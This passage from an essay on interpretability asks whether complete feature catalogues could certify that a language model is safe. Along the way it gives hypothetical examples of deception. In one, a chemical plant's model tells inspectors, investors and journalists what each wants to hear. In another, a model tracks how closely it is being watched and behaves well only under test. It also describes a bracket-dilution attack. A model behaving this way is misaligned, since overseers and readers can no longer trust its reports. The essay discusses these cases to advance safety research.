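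"Suitable" means that no two lists with at most K active features give the same or nearly the same activation. If two lists did, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of up to 2K directions that cancels out. The pentagon meets this condition for K = 1, because no two of its arrows lie on the same line. It fails for K = 2, because features 1 and 3 together can give the same activation as feature 2 alone. Checking a real model directly for K = 100 would mean testing every group of 200 features, and there are about 10¹¹³¹ such groups.

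When two combinations collide, the model's later layers also receive the same numbers in both cases, so the model will treat the two inputs alike unless the difference survives elsewhere, such as in another token's activation. An auditor who reports that feature 2 is active is then right about what the model will do next but wrong about what the text contains. An attacker could therefore trigger whatever feature 2 causes using a text unrelated to feature 2.

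Basis pursuit also solves a new optimisation problem for each activation. A sparse autoencoder's encoder and a network's next layer instead read each feature with one weighted sum, perhaps followed by a threshold. Garg and colleagues show that this simpler method needs many more dimensions than basis pursuit.

Their argument starts from interference, which is worst when the errors from all the other active features point the same way. To keep the total error below ε, any two directions should overlap by less than ε/K. Fitting N directions with overlaps below μ takes about ln(N)/μ² dimensions, so this takes about K² ln(N)/ε² dimensions. They also prove that any scheme needs at least about (K²/ln K) ln(N/K) dimensions, so no other choice of directions does much better. Adding a threshold does not change this.

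For 100 active features out of 34 million, these formulas give a lower bound of about 28,000 dimensions and an upper bound of 173,000, ignoring the constants and the tolerance. The corresponding number for basis pursuit was 1,270. The claim that a complete list lets an auditor recover the active features from activations is therefore much better supported for basis pursuit than for the autoencoders researchers actually use.

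These are worst-case results, and the average case is milder. If 100 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in an activation of 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference in any one read-out is only about 0.16. But across 34 million read-outs, about 23,000 absent features would still appear to have a strength above 0.5. Interference may well be lower in real networks, since training can place features that occur together at wider angles.

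### How many features a layer can store

Garg and colleagues' upper bound also shows how long a complete list could be. If the number of active features stays fixed, the number of features that a layer can store and read with weighted sums grows exponentially with its width, so doubling the width squares the number of features. An auditor therefore can't tell from a layer's width when her list is long enough.

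Elhage and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion by holding fixed the share of inputs on which each feature is active. Longer lists then mean more features active at once, and the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. The two results are compatible, because the exponential one applies when additional features are increasingly rare. That is probably closer to how language works, since there is always a more obscure person or place to know about.

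Garg and colleagues prove that such an arrangement exists, but not that training finds it. They also point out that the next layer can compute only as many weighted sums as it has neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons can't read 34 million features separately, so each neuron presumably works with mixtures of them. This suggests that a list of features may not be a list of what the next layer uses.

An auditor's list of connections should also record two directions for each feature, the one that earlier layers write and the one that later layers read, which may differ. For example, earlier layers might write "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. Later layers can still separate them perfectly by reading "cat" along (1, −0.75) and "happy" along (0, 1.25). An auditor who recorded only the written directions would wrongly conclude that the two features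 interfere.

### Whether there is only one complete list

Calling a list of features complete assumes that there is a definite set to find. Cunningham and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the list is unique under certain conditions. Each activation must be an exact sum of at most K feature directions, and the directions must satisfy the condition about 2K arrows. The inputs must also include every combination of K features at many different strengths.

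If another dictionary also describes every activation exactly but is shorter than the true list, it needs at least 2K active entries on some inputs. No dictionary of any length can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active entries on every input. The theorem doesn't rule out longer dictionaries that use K or more active entries, so uniqueness holds only among efficient lists.

Peng and colleagues explain the intuition by analogy to vocabulary. If someone always sees a tree next to a pavement, one word for both is enough. Once they also need to describe a tree without a pavement, two words work better.

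The condition about combinations is the hardest to accept for safety purposes. Peng and colleagues note that if two features always occur together in the data, no method can separate them. If every text in the plant's data that addresses an inspector also states a good figure, the auditor may get a single entry for both and label it "letters to inspectors".

Their second theorem is that a dictionary that is too small still finds real features, starting with the most common ones, if researchers set the sparsity correctly. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries matched features in all the larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method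 without sparsity.

This is decent evidence that the features in autoencoder dictionaries aren't just artifacts of the method, although 30% of the smaller dictionary's features had no consistent match. The result comes from embedding models, which don't write text or act, so it may not carry over to chatbots. The order of discovery is also a problem for auditors, because autoencoders find common features first and would therefore find the rarest ones last.

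### Segerie's objections

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the best-known case against enumerative safety in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). His main objection is that the question "is this feature dangerous?" is badly specified. A feature that seems to represent a gun may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a dangerous gun. He compares features to atoms, since it is hard to judge how dangerous a molecule is from the danger of each atom in it.

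The comparison is a good one, but it also gives some support to the other side. The atoms in hydrogen cyanide are also in every protein, so a list of atoms doesn't identify poisons. But a list of atoms and the bonds between them specifies the molecule, and a chemist who knows the structure can often say something about whether it is toxic. The analogy therefore counts against the claim about features much more than against the claim about circuits. Segerie thinks that restating the plan in terms of circuits doesn't work either, but the gun example alone doesn't show this.

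He also argues that the dangerous properties are high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Situational awareness probably includes features for the date, the location and the user's needs. These are all useful, so removing them would make the model less competitive. A defender can answer that the auditor doesn't have to remove these features, only to show that they don't feed into harmful behaviour. That is a fair reply to the point about competitiveness, but the auditor would still have to do all the work on combinations.

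A more difficult objection is that a model can rely on reasoning stored outside itself. Segerie's example is a system that looks up a recipe book and follows it. Similarly, the plant's model might have no circuit that connects inspectors with good figures, but read a company handbook with an instruction to give inspectors good figures. Its features would represent only "follow the handbook". No list of the model's features would contain the handbook, so the auditor would have to show that the model refuses such instructions from any document, which is again a claim about inputs.

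Segerie also quotes Hubinger's analogy for a deceptive model that isn't thinking about deception. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, though it might work one out when the chance came. An auditor with a complete list would find the general ability to plan, which any capable model has, but nothing that shows how the model would use it. None of the replies to Segerie deals with this very well.

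In a public debate that September, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), Segerie added that deception might be so diffuse that no single part of the model is deceptive. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, replied that a model that works well on new data must have a simpler description than its weights. He compared GPT-3 to a polynomial with the same number of parameters, 175 billion, fitted to internet text. He argued that the polynomial would fail on any text it had not seen, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 doesn't fail on new text, so he concluded that it must contain an algorithm with a much shorter description.

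Bushnaq thinks researchers struggle because they look at the wrong units. Someone who recorded every transistor in a laptop would make no progress by asking which transistors belong to the web browser. If they first translated the record into program code, they would find separate programs that hardly affect one another, and could understand them one at a time.

Segerie answered that some skills, such as the endgames that chess players memorise, may have no short description. Bushnaq accepted this for stored facts, but argued that researchers could set those aside as a kind of database and study the algorithm that uses them.

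I find Bushnaq's argument fairly convincing as a reason to think that a good description exists. It is less convincing as a reason to think people could use one, since a description a thousand times shorter than GPT-3's weights would still contain 175 million numbers. It also doesn't defend feature lists as they stand. Bushnaq said that interpretability was of basically no practical use at the time, and the only network he would say researchers had probably understood was a small one that does modular addition. Segerie noted on the transcript that *Towards Monosemanticity* had made him somewhat less sceptical about listing features.

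### Dense and compositional structure

A list also suits some kinds of structure better than others. Compressed sensing and sparse autoencoders both assume that only a few features are active at a time. Suppose a model keeps a running estimate of how closely its reader is checking its work, and updates it on every token. The sparsity penalty would apply to this estimate on every token, so an autoencoder may well leave it out or split it among many entries, each active on a narrower range of texts. An auditor would care a great deal about such an estimate, but might never see it as a single entry.

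Some structure doesn't fit along a single direction either. Shi and colleagues report that some quantities in trained language models vary along curves and that some concepts take up several dimensions, though nobody knows how common this is. If a model stored the time of day as a position on a circle, an autoencoder might list 24 separate entries, one for each hour. Adding five hours would be a rotation of the circle, which no entry on the list would represent.

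A list can miss a general policy in much the same way. Suppose the plant's model gives each reader the account they want to hear, using a different circuit for each audience. Inspectors get figures within legal limits, investors get rising profits and journalists get happy workers. Each circuit might look like ordinary tailoring to an audience, and the auditor would notice the policy only by comparing the circuits.

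If features come in families, as Olah hopes, that would help with the policy example and the number of combinations. In vision models, researchers found families of neurons that do the same thing at different orientations, sizes or colours, and the circuits that connect them follow the same pattern. Language models appear to have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. With 50,000 tokens and 100 languages, a single rule of one feature per token per language would describe up to 5 million features. A family of circuits that all choose a figure to suit the reader might also be easier to spot than any one of its members.

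Olah also suggests that the connections could reveal the families, because related features should connect more strongly to each other than to unrelated ones. There is some evidence for this in vision models. When a network has separate branches, similar neurons tend to gather in the same branch, and a similar organisation seems to appear even in networks without branches. The pattern breaks down in later layers, and Olah thinks superposition is probably the cause. An auditor would therefore need to undo superposition before she could use the families, so they can't help her compile the list.

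Families would also make exceptions more important, since a dangerous feature could be one that almost fits its family. A computer could compare each feature's connections with those its family's rule predicts and pass the exceptions to an auditor. If 1% of 34 million features were exceptions and the auditor spent a minute on each, the review would take almost three years of full-time work.

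## Small networks in which every mechanism has been listed

An auditor can examine every part of a network with a few thousand weights, and if the task is simple enough, she also knows the right answer for every possible input. Experiments on such networks test whether someone who knows how a network works can prove what it will do.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each copy has about 8,300 weights and one attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. On average, the copies get 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

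The researchers worked out the mechanism of one copy and then checked that the other 150 behave the same way. The head divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one smaller. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. In the sequence 12, 3, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 77% of the attention, the 40 gets about 23% and the others get almost none, so the network answers 41. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 8,000. In sequences such as 40, 40, 40, 41, the three 40s together get 47% of the attention, so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

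To turn this account into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that compute a number from a network's weights, and proved that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running a program on a particular network therefore proves that the network is at least that accurate. Wherever the account leaves something unexplained, the program assumes the value that would lower accuracy most. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does.

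The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and uses no understanding of how it works. A much shorter one relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For example, if the network answers correctly on 12, 12, 41, 30, on 3, 3, 41, 30 and on a few similar sequences, then a mixture of 12 and 3 can't cause an error on 12, 3, 41, 30 either, because the effect of the mixture lies between the effects of its parts. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst order for each combination instead of checking every order, which leaves fewer than 200,000 cases. The other 100 of the 102 proof strategies are shorter still. They use the fact that attention rises steadily with size to treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

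| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers together | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify the attention and the direct path from input to output further | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

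Checking the three-number sequences takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every sequence, and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. This is good evidence that explaining a mechanism can lead to a guarantee.

The evidence is stronger for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences, and running a network on all of them would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The three-number proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, in under two minutes.

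The guarantee is still weaker than the one enumerative safety promises. Anyone who only wants to know the average accuracy of a four-number network would do better to test it, since 100,000 random sequences would give the figure to within about 0.02 percentage points. The proof adds certainty, because it counts a sequence only after showing that the network gets it right. That amounts to a universal claim about 95.3% of the inputs. It says nothing about the remaining 790,000 or so sequences, of which the network actually gets only about 13,000 wrong. (The proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors of real computers to future work.)

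### What noise did to the bounds

The algebraic trick in the table shows how much a guarantee can depend on understanding how parts fit together. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is 0 or 10. The total is always 0. A program that finds the worst case for each part separately gets 0 for one and −10 for the other, which gives a worst-case total of −10. If the program first moves everything that depends on y into one part, it correctly gets 0. For the number networks, an adjustment of this kind raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

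The trick works only where researchers know the structure. Gross and colleagues call the rest structureless noise. The network computes its attention by multiplying four tables of weights, and the researchers can replace the product with a very simple table with little error, because the product's main component is about 620 times larger than the next. But when they simplified each of the four tables before multiplying, they had to assume that the four small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing.

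If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. This gap widens as a network grows, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a real network do not accumulate. An auditor with a feature catalogue would face the same problem when trying to bound the effect of its reconstruction error.

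Across all the strategies, proofs that used more of the mechanism were shorter but gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a simpler account leaves out more of what the network does. Among proofs of the same kind, though, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the account more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any account of a mechanism, whatever method produced it. A good account should give a tight bound from a short proof.

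Gross and colleagues studied networks that have attention but no neurons, and they call it an open question whether the approach can work on larger models. They think the difficulty lies mostly in interpretability itself, because the parts of their proofs that they could not shorten seemed to correspond to parts of the network that they did not understand.

### Addition on a circle

They named modular addition as their next case, this time with neurons. The one network that Bushnaq would say researchers had probably understood also performs this task. In addition modulo 113, the count starts again from 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023 how a one-layer transformer does this addition.

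The network places each number at an angle on a circle. Its attention and neurons then combine the angles of the two inputs, a and b, using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Each possible answer c gets a score that is approximately a sum of cosines:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here k is a frequency, the number of times the integers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle, and αₖ is its weight. The network uses only a few frequencies. When c is the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine is 1, and no other answer can score as high.

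A single frequency would work in principle, but a little noise could erase its margin. With k = 1 and a weight of 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, a margin of 0.0015. Adding a second frequency with k = 10 and the same weight raises the margin about a hundredfold, to 0.15, because answers that are close together at one frequency are further apart at the other.

The formula also allows a very short proof that the right answer always gets the highest score. The score depends only on a + b − c, so 112 comparisons are enough. Without the formula, the right answer would have to be compared with 112 wrong ones for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs, or about 1.4 million comparisons. But a computer can do that almost instantly, so in this case understanding the network gives no guarantee that exhaustive testing couldn't. The trained network also only approximates the formula,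 so a proof about the network itself has to bound the difference.

This is probably the clearest case of a mechanism that researchers can write down in full, but the description is a formula. A list with one entry per number would lose that formula, just as it would lose the circle used to store the time of day.

Small size doesn't guarantee this kind of success. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents models that are still uninterpreted despite having fewer than 1,500 parameters, less than a fifth as many as the number-comparing network.

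### Language models with readable circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

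The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search removed as much of the model as possible, by freezing components at their average values, while keeping performance above a fixed standard. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Deleting the small circuit and keeping everything else severely damaged performance.

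The quotation mark circuit has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron is active on both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. An auditor could read this circuit almost like a few lines of code.

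Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Longer text dilutes this average, so two opening brackets give 0.2 in 10 tokens but 0.02 in 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They could make it add an extra bracket to a flat list by placing unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. The dilution attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

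These predictions about new inputs are the kind of evidence that Shi and colleagues require at the highest of their six levels, and they would be useful to an auditor. But they revealed a fault, and finding a fault is easier than showing that none remain.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They knew which task each circuit performed, whereas an auditor going through a complete list would have to start from the components and work out their purpose. The researchers are optimistic that this is possible for the quotation mark circuit, whose main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. They think it would be difficult for the bracket circuit, because its six main channels have 283 connections and other components, left out of the simplified account, have another 1,217.

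Later work looked at single weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This partly supports the premise that researchers can describe each part correctly, but some weights remain unexplained.

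Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on training an ordinary model would have to spend $10 billion to $100 billion on a readable one. Gao and colleagues think that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit how fully anyone could read those networks.

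To avoid this cost, the researchers train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's activations to represent the other type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with that mark. A similar test on a different task had a smaller effect. They suggest building a sparse partner only for a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception. This would be much cheaper, but Elhage and colleagues doubt that analysis on a narrow subject can support claims about all inputs.

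### Bounding the details that a description leaves out

Two recent research programmes aim at guarantees that don't require anyone to read a list of every part. One concentrates on the leftover noise. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing renormalisation from physics, where it helps explain why engineers can predict the flow of water without tracking its molecules. Physicists average over the finest details of a system, rescale what is left, and repeat. They call effects that grow with each round relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. After 10 rounds, an effect of size 0.01 falls to about 0.00001 if it halves each time, or grows to about 10 if it doubles.

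If researchers could show that the parts missing from a description of a network are irrelevant in this sense, meaning that their effects shrink as the computation goes on, an auditor would have a reason to ignore them. That would support the fifth premise of enumerative safety and directly address the compounding noise in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

The approach also changes what counts as a complete catalogue. Greenspan and colleagues point out that enlarging a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may split a single entry for scientists into entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They see this as a change of resolution. On this view, an auditor could stop at a coarse list if she had a bound on the effect of the finer distinctions.

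This is a research agenda, and the researchers don't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. They speak of "guarantees—or at least diagnostics". They also haven't settled what should play the role of distance in a language model. They consider the length of the text and several properties of the activations, and expect that a natural scale, if there is one, will be some combination of these. Averaging is also a questionable way to find rare dangers, because a component that is active only when someone types a secret password contributes almost nothing to any average. The researchers would have to show that their procedure doesn't discard such a component.

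### Estimates that nobody needs to read

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, does not rely on human readers at all. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as estimating, more accurately than random testing could with the same amount of computing, how often a model will do something catastrophic.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events to happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes only about three million samples.

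Real networks will have much more complicated structure, and the centre expects an explanation of a network to be as long as the network itself and perhaps just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to compute the estimate. This would remove the need for correct labels and for an auditor who can recognise danger, but people would have to trust the algorithm.

The centre's main conjecture is the "matching sampling principle". Every network should have an explanation, not much longer than its weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random testing with the same amount of computation. The estimator has to handle randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. The centre also hopes that developers can build the explanation during training. If that took as much computation as the training did, the total would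 double, far less than the increase of 100 times or more for weight-sparse models.

The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it never assumes untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n binary digits as input, and a crude argument puts its average output at 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. A tester would conclude that the average is close to 1. The mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it changes only the values for those 100 inputs, having found no reason why the others should be similar. Because it doesn't generalise from tests, the estimator is suitable for models that behave well only when someone is testing them.

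*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the approximate average output of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that consist only of layers of neurons, without running them on sampled inputs. For example, suppose a neuron receives two independent inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with weights 3 and 4. Their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. After the ReLU replaces negative values with 0, the average is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. In later layers the inputs are no longer exactly normal or independent, so the method also tracks how the neurons' outputs vary together and, where more accuracy is needed, more complicated statistics of the same kind. It passes these from layer to layer until it reaches the output.

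Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers neurons with polynomial activation functions, and they tested the method on ReLU networks. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases over 100 times more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. Its advantage grew as the estimated events became rarer, which is encouraging for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes.

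These networks were untrained, however, with random weights, and their inputs were random numbers instead of text. The method gets worse as networks get deeper. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the centre to improve such estimates, calls handling trained networks "remarkably hard". The centre has made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Its executive director calls the whole agenda "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

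The Alignment Research Center also has a theoretical reason to doubt that anyone can always explain a finished network. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, no one could compile a complete list of its features from the weights alone. There is no obvious reason why training would do this to a model, but the possibility is why the centre wants to watch structure form during training. The same researcher admits that the centre has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of converting structure into better estimates.

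Gross and colleagues' proofs can't be wrong about the network they describe, though they may guarantee very little. The centre's estimates may be very accurate, but they rest on approximations that could be wrong for a particular network. Both concern averages over a specified set of inputs, whereas enumerative safety was supposed to cover every input. The centre tries to make up for this by searching for the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe and training the model against them.

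### The property to be proved

These experiments depend on a precise statement of what the network should do. Gross and colleagues' method can in principle cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. For their networks, the specification is just that the output equals the largest input. Modular addition is equally easy to specify.

An auditor can state part of what she wants from a real model as a formal rule. For the chemical plant's model, she could require that the figure in a report equals the reading on the gauge. But the model could escape this rule by reporting "within the usual range", or satisfy it by giving the right figure for the wrong week, without being honest. A general definition of honesty would have to specify what the model takes to be true and what a reader will conclude from its words and omissions. No one has a formula for this, so even with a complete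 account of every circuit, the auditor would have no theorem about honesty to prove.

The Alignment Research Center's plan has the same gap. It needs a "catastrophe detector" that marks each output as catastrophic or not, which the centre proposes building from other AI systems. The centre acknowledges that a model more capable than its detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate problem. In the longer run it wants a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good an output is, even if it is too slow to use directly. The function would have to distinguish an AI system that improves the user's situation from one that only makes the user believe it has improved. The researcher who describes the plan considers this the most neglected part of the agenda, and expects it will be years before the centre can test any approach.

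## How complete the feature catalogues of real language models are

Researchers have explained networks of a few thousand weights well enough to prove things about them. For commercial language models they have only feature catalogues, usually for one layer at a time. Before treating such a catalogue as complete, an auditor needs to know how much it misses. Several groups have tried to measure this since 2023, starting with very small models and reaching GPT-4 by mid-2024.

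### How to measure a catalogue

The most common measure is the share of variance that a catalogue rebuilds. If x is the true activation, x̂ the rebuilt one and m the average activation over many tokens, then

share rebuilt = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

A catalogue that always returned the average activation would score 0%, and a perfect one would score 100%. Because the formula squares the distances, a catalogue can score fairly well and still have a large error. One that explains 65% of the variance leaves 35% unexplained. The square root of 0.35 is 0.59, so the catalogue's error is typically about 59% as large as the activation's distance from the average.

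Researchers can also measure how much the missing part matters to the model. They put x̂ in place of x, let the later layers run as usual, and see how much worse the model predicts text. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) Raw losses are hard to interpret, so researchers often compare them with the loss after they have destroyed the layer completely:

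loss recovered = (loss with layer destroyed − loss with layer rebuilt) / (loss with layer destroyed − original loss)

The share of the loss that a catalogue recovers depends heavily on how researchers destroy the layer for comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, and rises to 3.5 when the layer's activations are rebuilt from the catalogue. If setting the whole layer to zero gives a loss of 10, the catalogue recovers 93%. If researchers instead replace the layer's activations with their average and the loss is 6, the same catalogue recovers only 83%.

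Neither measure shows which features are missing. To find out, researchers can list things that the model demonstrably knows, such as the chemical elements, and check whether each one has a feature. This is probably the closest to what an auditor wants to know, but it can't count the missing features for concepts that nobody has thought of.

The remaining measure is stability. Researchers train two autoencoders from different random starting points on the same activations and count how many features of one have a close match in the other. If the model has a definite list of features and the method finds it, most features should match.

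### The first catalogues

Cunningham and colleagues published the first of these results, for Pythia-70M, in September 2023. When they replaced just one of the model's layers, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 25. They had more trouble with layers of neurons than with the residual stream. In a dictionary with twice as many entries as a layer had neurons, fewer than half the entries might be active often enough to label.

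A month later, Bricken and colleagues reported results for a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Relative to a baseline with all the neurons set to zero, a dictionary of 4,096 entries recovered 79% of the loss, and one of 131,072 entries recovered 94.5%. They asked readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of features, with each further percentage point needing more new features than the last.

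The researchers also tested whether the features belong to the network or only to the text. An autoencoder trained on text about chemistry might find a "chemistry" feature in almost any network, because the patterns are already in the words. They shuffled the weights of their transformer at random, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of text, and the researchers could make little sense of them. This is good evidence that the richer features in the trained network come from what it learned, and it gives some support to the premise that the computation splits into features. But the transformer had only one layer, which is the easiest case because no later layers process the features further.

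### Claude 3 Sonnet and the London boroughs

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three catalogues for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each catalogue, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations.

Many entries in the catalogues appear to do nothing. Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of the smallest catalogue was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live entries. An auditor can't simply discard the dead entries, because the test can't distinguish a useless entry from one that is very rarely active. A feature that is active on one token in 100 million has a 90% chance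 of staying inactive throughout such a sample.

The researchers tested which concepts the catalogues covered by giving the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recording the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. The model could list all of the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest catalogue had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

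Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the autoencoders' training data. Common names nearly always had a feature, and rare ones nearly always lacked one. A catalogue had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one over the catalogue's number of live entries. For the largest catalogue, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. If the rule holds for longer catalogues, a catalogue would need roughly a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

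This finding makes the gaps predictable, but it's a problem for enumerative safety because the features that worried Olah most were rare ones. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled the text on which Anthropic had trained the model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether frequency in the autoencoders' text or in the model's text matters. If it's the autoencoders' text, an auditor could look for rare dangers by adding a lot of text about them, but she would still have to know which dangers to write about.

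Some missing features may not be needed. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together represent New York City without a feature of its own. A borough with no entry in the catalogue may therefore still be represented in the reconstructed activation, but an auditor who reads the entries one by one won't find it.

A catalogue of the middle layer's features also can't cover the whole model, however long it is. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are spread across several layers. Using the residual stream helps, but it still misses any part of a feature that later layers supply.

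### GPT-4 and two ways to report one number

Less than a month later, OpenAI published a catalogue of 16 million entries for GPT-4. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, built it by training a TopK autoencoder on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Changes to the training procedure helped reduce the share of dead entries to 7%, so the catalogue had more live entries than Anthropic's despite being half as long.

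When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt from their feature catalogue, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline that sets the layer's activations to zero. They put this figure in a footnote because they think it is misleading. Setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a very poor catalogue scores well by comparison.

The preferred measure in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is how much computing a developer would need to train an ordinary model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the catalogue's reconstruction of its activations. This was 10% of the computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so the 1.8% that the catalogue failed to recover corresponds to the difference between GPT-4 and a model trained with a tenth of the computing. This measure is more useful to an auditor because some of the more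 worrying abilities are presumably among those that distinguish a capable model from a weaker one.

| Catalogue | Model and layer | Entries | Entries still active | Result with rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M, layer 2 | not stated with the result | not stated with the result | Perplexity 40 instead of 25 |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model, neurons | 4,096 | 3,928 | 79% of loss recovered (zero baseline) |
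| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 34 million | about 12 million | At least 65% of variance rebuilt |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, five-sixths through | 16 million | about 15 million | Loss of a model with 10% of the training compute |

The four results use different measures on different models, so the table doesn't show a trend.

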